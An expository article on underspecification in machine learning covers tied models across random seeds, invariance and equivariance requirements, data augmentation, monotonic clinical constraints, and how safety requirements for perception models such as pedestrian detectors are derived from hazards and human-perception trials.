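# Narrowing underspecification with invariance requirements, data augmentation and domain constraints

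## What underspecification is and what an added requirement can remove

A machine-learning training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. Developers usually choose between models by held-out accuracy, which can't distinguish these models, so the chosen model's behavior in unfamiliar conditions may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training. One family of remedies adds a requirement to the training. The output may be required not to depend on something, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that took a scan, or to obey a law, such as that a later cancer stage never raises the predicted chance of survival. Developers hope the requirement removes the models that would go wrong and keeps one that would not.

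*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the usual starting point for the subject. Its argument needs a few definitions first.

### Training, testing and the models that tie

A model is a function f with adjustable parameters that turns an input x into a prediction. A loss L measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

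R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual workflow around this formula. Developers split their data at random into a training set and a held-out set. They fix a class of models, for instance by choosing a neural network's architecture, and fit the parameters by ERM. Then they revise their choices by trial and error, using performance on the held-out set. Because the split is random, the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The test is therefore in-distribution, and two models that differ only off-distribution get the same score.

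A model is near-optimal if its held-out loss is within a small tolerance of the best its model class can achieve. The set of such models is closely related to what statisticians call a Rashomon set. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Teney and colleagues measure the degree of underspecification by finding the largest group of models in the class that all have low training and validation loss and disagree with one another on nearly every off-distribution input, then calculating the group's share of the whole class by volume. Nobody can compute that share for a large network, but the definition shows that underspecification depends on the model class as well as the data. If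 the models in a class cannot disagree in this way, the class is not underspecified, however poor the data.

### An example with two features

Suppose that every training example has two features, x1 and x2, that x2 always equals x1, and that the label is y = x1 plus noise. The model is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Since the features coincide, its output on any training example is (w1 + w2)·x1, and with squared loss the expected loss comes to

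(w1 + w2 − 1)² · E[x1²] + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights enter only through their sum. Every pair with w1 + w2 = 1 reaches the minimum, σ², and reaches it on held-out data too, because x2 equals x1 there as well.

At the input (1, −1), the two features differ and the output is w1 − w2. The weight pair (1, 0) predicts 1, (½, ½) predicts 0, (0, 1) predicts −1 and (3, −2) predicts 5. Pairs that score perfectly on the held-out test can predict any number at this input, and even a million more examples from the same source would not narrow that range.

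The pair of weights that training returns depends on the random starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss falls at the same rate in w1 as in w2, so each step adds the same amount to both and leaves w1 − w2 unchanged. This difference is the model's prediction at (1, −1), so the starting weights determine the prediction there. A small penalty on the size of the weights, a common addition to the loss, would bring every run to very nearly (½, ½), and all the models would then predict very nearly 0 at that point. Their agreement would give no reason to believe the prediction, because the right answer is 1 if y continues to follow x1.

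Requiring that the output not depend on x2 sets w2 = 0 but leaves w1 free. The training data alone leave the whole line w1 + w2 = 1. Together, the requirement and the data leave only the model (1, 0), which predicts 1. The training data equally support the requirement that the output not depend on x1, which the model (0, 1) meets at the same loss. Knowing that x1 is the feature to keep therefore requires information from outside the training data.

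Teney and colleagues define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. In their example, image labels correlate with both an object and its usual surroundings, such as birds and nature. Either cue predicts the label, and only knowledge from outside the dataset establishes that "bird" refers to the shape. This knowledge is specific to the task, since color might be a better cue than shape for reading traffic signs. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, place the gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that their pipeline enforces.

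### Same pipeline, different seeds

Nobody can plot the full set of tied models for a network with millions of weights, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They ran one pipeline many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the models scored alike on held-out data. Then they applied stress tests, which measure something the held-out score does not: performance on a subgroup, performance on data from a shifted distribution, or whether the output changes when a tester alters one aspect of the input. If changing the seed does not change held-out accuracy but greatly changes the result of a stress test, the pipeline does not determine the model's behavior under stress.

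In their main vision experiment, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between seeds. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. The standard deviation depended on the type of corruption, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. D'Amour and Heller report a similar effect in medical imaging, where an eye-disease model's accuracy on photographs from a camera type absent from training varied with the seed more than the ordinary validation results would have suggested.

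Models trained with different seeds can score differently on a finite test set even when they are equally good. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences by estimating how much scores would vary if each model's errors fell independently across examples. Any variation beyond that amount is real. For 1,000 copies of the smaller ResNet-18, the real standard deviation in accuracy on ImageNet was 0.034 points, so the models were closer to equal than their scores implied. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings, it was 0.257 points. The off-distribution differences are therefore real but modest in this case. Among fifty runs, some pair would typically differ by more than a point.

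Models with similar training losses can generalize very differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on statements of geometric relations between 5,175 cities, with each city represented only by a string of characters. They then trained each model further to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The models' losses after the first stage fell within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on angles that mixed the two groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Held-out accuracy on unmixed angles, with a median of 0.89, did not predict which models would generalize, and only two of the 27 models with the lowest first-stage loss were among the fifteen best generalizers. The experiment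 uses a toy world, built so that the experimenters know the true map, but it shows that a good score on one kind of input can be a poor guide to performance on a closely related kind.

A seed experiment probably understates the problem. In the two-feature example, a developer who always started with weights close to zero would get a model close to (½, ½) every time and would find no disagreement at (1, −1), even though the line of tied models is unchanged. Wide spread between seeds establishes underspecification, but agreement may only mean that the training method consistently favors similar models.

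The spread also makes methods harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two seeds of one method can differ significantly, a significant difference between single models from two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper uses simulation to estimate how much stricter the standard for such claims should be in medical imaging.

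### When the right model ties and when it loses

Models can fail outside the training distribution for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from structural failure, in which the most accurate model in training is the wrong one. In their example, doctors mark suspicious lesions with ink before photographing them, so the ink helps to predict cancer in a set of clinical photographs. A model that uses the ink will beat one that looks only at the lesion, on both the training data and any held-out part of it, but will fail on patients whom no doctor has marked. Held-out testing therefore favors the wrong model. In an underspecified failure, the right model is among the most accurate, but nothing in the pipeline selects it over the other accurate models.

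A small change to the two-feature example turns one case into the other. Suppose that in training x2 equals y, including its noise, instead of equalling x1. The pair (0, 1) then has a loss of zero while (1, 0) still has a loss of σ², so the two no longer tie.

This distinction determines whether a requirement reduces held-out accuracy. Restricting training to models that meet the requirement cannot raise the lowest achievable loss if one of the best models already meets it. In the underspecified case such a model exists by assumption, so D'Amour and colleagues argue that constraints can produce good behavior without reducing accuracy. In the structural case no near-optimal model meets the requirement, so imposing it must reduce held-out accuracy, by exactly σ² in the altered example. This reduction is not a reason to reject the requirement, because the lost accuracy would not have survived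 deployment. But a developer who still selects models by held-out score will reject the right one.

D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict acute kidney injury from health records. They found that the random seed affected how much a model relied on the patient's physiology and how much on hospital routine, such as the time of day. A model trained without the timestamp scored 0.368 on held-out data, against 0.346 to 0.366 for models that had it, so requiring a model to ignore the timestamp did not lower the held-out score.

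Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested the argument more systematically, on records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. They used a survey of five clinicians to help choose nine features, including age and tumor stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted ten-year survival. Even after training on more than 68,000 patients, a model without these constraints violated several of them. For example, its predicted survival went up and down as the stage advanced. Adding the constraints removed these reversals and did not change the model's ability to rank survivors above non-survivors (0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The team repeated the comparison at eighteen training-set sizes from 100 to 8,000, with 300 random samples at each. The constraints did no harm at any size and helped at the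 two smallest. We would expect this result if the constrained model was already one of the tied models. It does not prove the clinicians right, because the score cannot distinguish the constrained model from the unconstrained one.

The argument that an added requirement need not reduce accuracy holds for "the output must not depend on x2", but not for the stricter requirement that the output be statistically independent of x2. In the original two-feature example, the model (1, 0) ignores x2, but its output is perfectly correlated with x2 in training because x1 is. Making the output statistically independent of x2 would require w1 + w2 = 0, which gives a model that outputs zero for every training example. Research on invariant representations studies this stricter kind of requirement. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) starts from the point that,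 when a label and an attribute are statistically dependent, making a model's internal representation independent of the attribute necessarily worsens prediction of the label. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that full accuracy and full independence may be impossible to achieve together, while a representation that never varies achieves independence trivially. Whoever writes an invariance requirement therefore has to choose which of the two meanings they intend.

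### How a requirement can disappoint

An added requirement can be wrong. In the two-feature example, requiring that the output not depend on x1 leaves a single model, which does as well on held-out data as its rival and predicts −1 at (1, −1). Yang and Park produced the same effect by experiment. When they fed the true coordinates of each city into their network, accuracy on the mixed angles rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they fed in shuffled coordinates, the network still fitted the unmixed angles, but accuracy on the mixed ones stayed at 0.17. Real requirements are rarely so clearly true or false. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that timing in a hospital record is not purely a matter of operations. A blood test that a doctor orders at three in the morning, for example, is itself a sign that the patient may be doing badly. A requirement's value also depends on how the data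 arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) warns that methods suited to one causal structure may not work for another.

A correct requirement can also fail to constrain the model. Removing the timestamp is meant to make the kidney model ignore the time of day, but D'Amour and colleagues could still predict the time of day from the remaining data with 85% accuracy. The same problem would arise in the two-feature table if a third column, x3, copied x2. Deleting x2 would leave every pair with w1 + w3 = 1 tied as before, though the developer would think the requirement had been met.

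A requirement may also remove little or nothing because the data had already settled the direction it concerns. The requirement "the output must rise when x1 and x2 rise together" is true, and any training method could satisfy it, but it removes no pair with w1 + w2 = 1 because every such pair already satisfies it. The accuracies of the fifty image classifiers had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points under changed brightness, so a brightness requirement could remove little disagreement in accuracy. A pixelation requirement could remove far more, since the standard deviation under pixelation was 2.4 points.

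## What it means to require an invariance

The requirement in the two-feature example that the output not depend on x2 is a simple case of invariance. Let T be a transformation that changes x2 and leaves x1 alone. A model f is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every input x. For the linear model, this is the condition w2 = 0 again. The definition mentions neither the labels nor the distribution of the data. A tester can therefore check it at inputs that never occur in training, such as (1, −1), without knowing the right answers there.

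Invariance does not show that a model is good, because a model that gives the same answer to every input also meets the requirement. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found that image networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks trained or designed to be invariant.

### Matching changes and tolerances

Sometimes the output ought to change along with the input. If someone rotates a photograph, the box that an object detector draws around a car should rotate too. This is equivariance:

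f(Tx) = T′f(x)

where T′ is the prescribed change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing.

Trained networks rarely satisfy either equation exactly, so a practical requirement needs a tolerance ε and a distance d between outputs, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities:

d(f(Tx), T′f(x)) ≤ ε for every x in S and every T in R

Here S is the set of inputs to which the requirement applies and R is the range of transformations. Kvinge and colleagues measure an average instead of the worst case. For invariance, they measure the distance between the output for each transformed version of an input and the mean output over all its versions, then average these distances over the inputs and transformations. The average is easier to estimate than the worst case, but it is a weaker guarantee, because an average deviation of 0.005 could mean a deviation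 of 0.5 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest.

### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

A still weaker requirement is only that average performance stay the same. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into "car" and "no car" and gets 900 right. A tester adds artificial fog to all of them, and the classifier again gets 900 right, so its accuracy is still 90%. It may have given the same answer to every photograph both times, or the fog may have flipped 200 answers, turning 100 right answers wrong and all 100 wrong answers right.

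At most 200 predictions could have flipped. If the fog leaves the correct labels unchanged, two correct predictions for the same photograph must agree, so the share of flips can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives this bound for two models on the same inputs and notes that accuracy alone does not determine how much they disagree. On nine chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that two retrainings on resampled data differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on 8% to 22% of individual predictions. That experiment changes the model rather than the input, but the same reasoning applies.

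*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines two separate requirements. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy on transformed images to be at least as high as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the share of unchanged predictions to be at least as high as it is for barely altered images. In the paper's example, a model classifies three photographs and six versions with altered brightness. It is right on a third of each set, so it passes the first requirement. It keeps its original prediction on all three of the most mildly altered versions but on only five of the six overall, so it fails the second. Only the first requirement takes labeled images to check, but a model can meet the second by repeating its mistakes on the altered images.

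### Invariance across environments

Researchers also use "invariance" for a relation in the data. Let φ(x) be some features of the input, and let e stand for an environment, such as a hospital. The relation between features and label is invariant if

P(y | φ(x)) is the same in every environment e

Suppose that the label y equals x1 plus noise in two hospitals, but x2 = x1 in the first and x2 = −x1 in the second. The average label for a given x1 is x1 in both hospitals, so the condition holds for x1. For a given x2, the average label is x2 in the first hospital and −x2 in the second, so the condition fails for x2. Checking this requires data from both hospitals and a record of which hospital each example came from, but no transformation has to be named in advance. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for features that meet a version of this condition.

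### Groups, orbits and changes that nobody can undo

Much of the theory assumes that the transformations form a group. For example, a square image has four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, including the one that leaves it unchanged. Applying any two in succession gives the same result as one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, here the same picture in up to four orientations. Every image belongs to exactly one orbit. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) note in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* that an invariant function is constant on each orbit, so an invariant model must give the same answer for every image in an orbit.

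Many real changes have no inverse. *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) treats Gaussian blurs as a semigroup, a set whose members can be combined but need not have inverses. Two blurs in succession make a larger blur, and no blur sharpens the image again. *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) defines equivariance for semigroups to handle shrinking an image, which discards pixels. Fog and occlusion also destroy information.

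The missing inverse matters for what a requirement can ask. A black patch over the left half of an 8 and over the left half of a 3 may leave identical pictures. Exact invariance to the patch would then imply

f(8) = f(patched 8) = f(patched 3) = f(3)

and the model could no longer tell the digits apart even without the patch. The requirement has to exclude patches that hide what distinguishes the classes.

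Rotations of up to 15 degrees do not form a group, because two of them can add up to 30 degrees. If the requirement applied to every image, including those already rotated, twelve steps of 15 degrees would turn a digit upside down, and exact invariance at each step would force the upside-down digit to get the same output as the upright one. With a tolerance of ε per step, the output could drift by up to 12ε. The requirement therefore has to specify S as well as R. If S contains only upright digits, the requirement covers only images within 15 degrees of upright.

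### Small perturbations, order and conservation

Robustness to small perturbations is a different property, although the formula looks similar. It requires f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than some radius, including changes with unnatural patterns. Hu and colleagues object that checks for this robustness cover only changes that people can barely see, while frost or a change of light may visibly alter a road scene and still leave a car easy to recognize. Neither property implies the other, since making every pixel much brighter takes an image far outside a small radius, and a faint pattern of noise is not a change of brightness.

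Unlike invariances, order and conservation constraints allow the output to change. The prostate-cancer models in the previous section were required never to predict better survival for a higher tumor stage. A model that ignores stage and one whose predicted survival falls steeply with stage both meet that constraint. A conservation law fixes a relation between quantities, such as the mass entering and leaving a pipe, but lets each quantity vary.

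### When the transformation changes the right answer

Let f\* be the function that gives the correct answer. Requiring invariance to a transformation T at an input x is appropriate only where f\*(Tx) = f\*(x). The inputs and transformations that satisfy this equation make up the label-preserving range. Requiring invariance outside this range forces errors.

The standard example is a 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, derive a lower bound on an invariant classifier's error. The classifier gives one answer per orbit, so at best it picks the most common label in each, and its error is at least the total probability of the other labels. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data and share their orbits, the error is at least 10%. The team trained a network invariant to quarter-turns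 and reflections on printed digits. It recognized 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, while an ordinary network recognized 95% and 96%. The invariant network's overall accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the predicted ceiling of 90%, perhaps because a rotated 9 does not quite match a 6 in some fonts.

Wang and colleagues call an imposed symmetry correct where the transformed input occurs in the data with the matching label, and incorrect where it occurs with a different label. They call it extrinsic where the transformed input never occurs, as with an upside-down 4. The extrinsic case matters most for underspecification, because the requirement settles an answer that the data leave open. But an extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades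 of gray, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

Traffic signs need different rules for different classes. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) warns that flipping or rotating confuses left-turn with right-turn signs, and in *CURE-TSR* (2017) adding flipped images to the training data reduced average recognition accuracy by more than 6.5%. But a mirrored left arrow is a valid right arrow, so *CeyMo* (2021), a dataset of road markings, uses mirrored arrows as extra examples of the opposite class. This amounts to equivariance, with the label swapped when the image is mirrored. *CeyMo* does not mirror images with bus-lane, cycle-lane and "slow" markings, because those lose their meaning when mirrored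 and no label would be right.

Whether a chest X-ray model should be invariant to mirroring depends on what it predicts. Mirroring the image does not change whether the lungs contain fluid, but it changes which lung does and whether the heart is on the usual side. In situs inversus, a rare condition, the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. According to the case report *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient*, physicians commonly misread such an X-ray as normal because they view the film reversed.

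Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, tested two systems that label organs in CT scans. Developers of such systems often leave mirrored scans out of training, since these would confuse left with right unless the labels were swapped as well. The correct requirement would be

f(Mx) = πMf(x)

where M mirrors the image or the map of labels, and π swaps the names of paired organs, so that a left kidney becomes a right one while a spleen remains a spleen. Rassekh mirrored each scan, ran the system, mirrored the result back and compared it with the result for the original. The kidneys behaved as the formula requires: every kidney voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) found in both runs had the opposite side's label. The spleen did not. On a scale where 1 means that the two results coincide and 0 that they do not overlap, the average was 0.00 for the spleen and between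 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one scan both systems put the spleen label on the liver and the liver label on the spleen. Leaving out mirrored scans avoided a false invariance, but it also left the true equivariance untaught. The test measures consistency and not accuracy, and it used artificial mirror images instead of scans of people with the condition, who number about one in 10,000.

A classifier can safely ignore the color of a car, but the color of a flower helps identify it. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) built a task in which a network had to name both a digit and its color (red, green or blue). The three colors were equally common in the test set, so a network that ignored color could be right at most a third of the time. Their two color-invariant networks scored 24% and 29%, while an ordinary network scored 72%. A color-equivariant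 network, which applies the same shape detectors in every color but keeps track of the color, scored 91%. A small shift in hue, such as one caused by a change in lighting, might still leave the flower's label unchanged, so an invariance requirement has to state how large a shift it covers.

The range of the transformations also affects learning when every transformation preserves the label. Bouyahia and colleagues derive a bound in which larger transformations do more to prevent overfitting but move the augmented data further from the data the model will be used on.

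### A symmetric task with asymmetric data

An invariance requirement can be true for every input and still discard useful information. A chair is a chair at any angle, but the chairs in a dataset may all stand upright. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) uses the term distributional symmetry breaking for cases where an input and its transformed version are not equally likely, p(x) ≠ p(Tx), although the correct answer is the same for both. The paper includes the 6 and the 9 as an example, treating a rotated 6 as a 6 that happens to look like a 9. Under this interpretation, the invariance is true, but imposing it still removes the cue that separates the two digits.

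Their test for asymmetry needs no labels. It applies random transformations to half of the dataset, leaves the other half alone and trains a small network to tell the halves apart. If the data are symmetric, the network can do no better than 50% on held-out examples. If the data are upright digits and the transformations are quarter-turns, the best possible score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the image unchanged. The network scored 86.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With rotations in three dimensions, it scored 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 three-dimensional models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a collection of small molecules.

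An equivariant network cannot use this asymmetry. Suppose that the loss L does not change when prediction and label undergo the same transformation. Then for each training example

L(f(Tx), Ty) = L(Tf(x), Ty) = L(f(x), y)

Rotating an example does not change the loss for any setting of the weights, so gradient descent from the same starting point takes exactly the same steps on upright data and on randomly rotated data.

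Losing orientation matters if orientation helps to predict the label. Training on randomly rotated copies reduced accuracy on the original ModelNet40 test set from 78.1% to 62.0%. On QM9, where the asymmetry was even stronger, the same treatment helped or did little harm for nearly all the molecular properties. To explain the difference, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the label from orientation alone. For ModelNet40, this worked 1.41 times as well as it did after random rotation, while for the QM9 properties they tested, the ratio was at most 1.05. These results fit their explanation, but they have not yet found a threshold above which imposing the symmetry stops being worthwhile.

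Their theory for linear regression also gives mixed results. With n examples, d features and noise variance σ², ordinary regression has an expected excess error of σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is comfortably larger than d. Full augmentation replaces d with the smaller number of invariant features, so it always helps in this case. With 100 examples and 50 features, of which 10 are invariant, the error falls from about 1.02σ² to 0.11σ². When features outnumber examples, as in many neural networks, augmentation can hurt if the features it removes correlate strongly with those it keeps.

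The original held-out test in the ModelNet40 comparison used upright objects, so it measured only the accuracy lost by requiring rotation invariance. On randomly rotated test objects, the network trained without rotation fell from 78.1% to 16.9%, while one trained with rotation scored 62.4%. Rotation invariance therefore lowers accuracy by about 16 points if every object in deployment stands upright and raises it by about 45 points if objects arrive at any angle.

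## Where invariance requirements come from and how they are justified

Developers can't get the inputs S, the range R or the tolerance ε of an invariance requirement from the training data. For safety-critical systems, they usually start from the harm an error could cause and work down to requirements on the model.

### From a hazard to a requirement

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers usually identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, choose measures against them, and then write the safety requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents this process for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not.

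SMIRK's developers found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, which the driver could not counteract. They therefore required the car to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and then translated this into numerical requirements for the network. The network has to recognize pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 meters in that time, which fits the 80-meter limit in most of the requirements. Within 50 meters, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians.

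The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, determines which variations the network must withstand. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It excludes darkness and rain, so the network doesn't need to be invariant to them. Within the ODD, the network must recognize pedestrians irrespective of their size, appearance and upright pose. The developers added size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the requirements document. The simulated pedestrians are men, women, boys and male road workers, but not girls, so "irrespective of appearance" covers a narrower range than the wording suggests.

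A wider ODD needs a more systematic search for scene changes. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) recommends looking for variation among the people or objects in the domain, variation from outside conditions, and known weaknesses of the technology. Hu and colleagues, whose two reliability requirements appeared in the previous section, used a checklist called CV-HAZOP. Its 1,470 entries list what can go wrong with the light, the medium it passes through, the object, the camera and the algorithm. The team kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent. They then took 50 transformations from existing software and identified which part of the vision process each one alters, and how. Defocus blur, for instance, matches an entry about camera focus. Forty-five of the transformations matched an entry, and 31 of those could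 vary continuously. Keeping one transformation per entry left eight. Because the team started from existing software, the final list could not include a hazard for which nobody had programmed a transformation.

An earlier paper by the same group, Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, adds that each output of a detector needs its own rule. Applied to pedestrians, the mapping looks like this:

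| Change in the scene | Transformation of the image | Required effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The light becomes brighter or dimmer | Brightness change | None |
| The camera loses focus | Defocus blur | None |
| The camera produces more noise | Added Gaussian noise | None |
| The pedestrian stands elsewhere in the view | Shift of the pedestrian | The box moves equally; its label and size stay the same |
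| The pedestrian wears different clothes | No formal transformation yet | None |

Suppose that SMIRK's developers extend the ODD from overhead sun to all daylight. A finished requirement for brightness could then read:

> This requirement applies to daylight camera images of a dry, rural single-lane road, each showing one upright pedestrian at most 50 meters away. After any brightness change with a visual change of at most 0.80, the detector may miss a previously detected pedestrian in no more than 3% of these images.

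The first sentence defines S and comes from the ODD. The second defines R, on a scale from 0 (no visible harm to the image) to 1 (nothing recognizable left). The 3% tolerance follows from the hazard. If the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in unaltered images and may miss at most 7%, the brightness change may add at most three percentage points. A companion requirement would limit how many pedestrians the detector reports only after the change, to guard against ghost braking. The 0.80 is a placeholder, because neither the hazard nor the ODD determines how strong an image change the detector should withstand.

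### Letting people set the range

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed basing this limit on human perception, so that a detector should withstand any change that would not alter what a person perceives. Their first method, which needed no participants, adds more and more noise to an image until a formula based on human vision predicts that people would notice. For one street scene, the formula gave a limit of 0.067 for the noise variance. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original image, which made it more accurate but still violated invariance.

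If people can't see a change, it can hardly alter what they recognize. Visible changes need a separate argument, and for these Hu and colleagues ran trials in their 2022 study. They first needed a common scale, because the same brightness setting can wash out a bright photograph and reveal detail in a dark one. Their measure of visual change, Δv, is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise

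Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives.

About 2,000 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of the eight transformations, the team paired 1,000 photographs with altered versions. Five people judged every image, which gave 40,000 judgments of altered images and 40,000 of originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The team then sorted the pairs by Δv and set the limit at the point where people began to do significantly worse, according to a statistical test.

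Each transformation has two limits. The correctness-preservation limit is the point where people's accuracy drops, and the prediction-preservation limit is the point where they begin to change their answers. People's accuracy held up to 0.98 for defocus blur, but only up to 0.48 for color jitter, a random shift in colors. For changes in contrast, people's answers became less consistent from 0.28, even though their accuracy held up to 0.77.

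The limits apply only to the task and the kind of image in the trial. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. Within one collection the limits seem stable, since two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images, gave statistically indistinguishable results. A team building a pedestrian detector would therefore need a new trial with road scenes, but not one for every test set. The team would also need to record its limits carefully, to avoid discrepancies like the one in Hu and colleagues' brightness results, where the text gives limits of 0.80 and 0.86 but the table gives 0.87 for both.

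### What the tested models did

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 photographs and alter each photograph by a random amount within the limit. They estimate the model's shortfall Δ, which is the required score minus the actual score, and its standard error σ. The model passes if

Δ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

which corresponds to 95% confidence that there is no shortfall. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the shortfall in accuracy was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0145, so the model failed.

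None of the 13 models met the requirements at this level of confidence. The ImageNet models' accuracy fell short by at most about half a percentage point, and the CIFAR-10 models' by 0.8 to 8 points. Some ImageNet models slightly exceeded their prediction-preservation target, but not by enough to pass.

All the models failed partly because of the pass rule. A perfectly invariant model has a true shortfall of zero, so it would usually fail, no matter how many images the test included. To pass reliably, a model must do better on altered images than on the originals. Allowing a small shortfall would fix this problem. If the requirement allowed two points, ResNet-50 would meet both of its noise requirements.

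The target for prediction-preservation also needs care, because it comes from the model's own consistency on barely altered images. Hu and colleagues describe one model's predictions as inconsistent, because it ranked first of six for accuracy under Gaussian noise but fifth for prediction-preservation. But the model kept 99.7% of its predictions, more than any of the other five, and ranked low because its target, 99.8%, was the highest. For a hazard such as a missed pedestrian, an absolute limit makes more sense than one that rises as the model improves.

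### How far human judgment can justify a requirement

When people are wrong, the human standard requires a false invariance, as it would with the physicians who misread X-rays of patients with mirrored organs. Correctness-preservation gives some protection because it compares the model with labels made without time pressure instead of with the viewers' quick answers. But people also make those labels, so the labels can be wrong too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labeled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81% of their own earlier labels. AMLAS cites a study of eye images in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

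People may also draw on knowledge that the model lacks, such as that a child often follows a ball into the road. The 0.2-second display reduces this advantage because it leaves almost no time to think. But a driver watches a scene for several seconds and can probably cope with worse images than the participants could, so the trials may set the limit too low for the road. This matters less if the result serves as a minimum, as Hu and colleagues present it.

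A model could also exceed human limits. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 7,718 participants, 14 types of image corruption, 16 object categories and 21 models. Under Gaussian noise, no model matched human accuracy over the whole range from intact to unrecognizable, but the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. Developers could reasonably require better-than-human performance where the hazard is severe.

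Shen and colleagues measured the average person's performance to limit the influence of outliers. But average accuracy could be 95% even if one person in ten were only guessing between two answers. Averaging over images also hides differences. A brightness limit calculated over all pedestrians could be far too generous for those in dark clothes, whom people may lose sight of much earlier. Separate limits for such groups would help but would require larger trials, and budget had already restricted the 2022 study to one kind of object.

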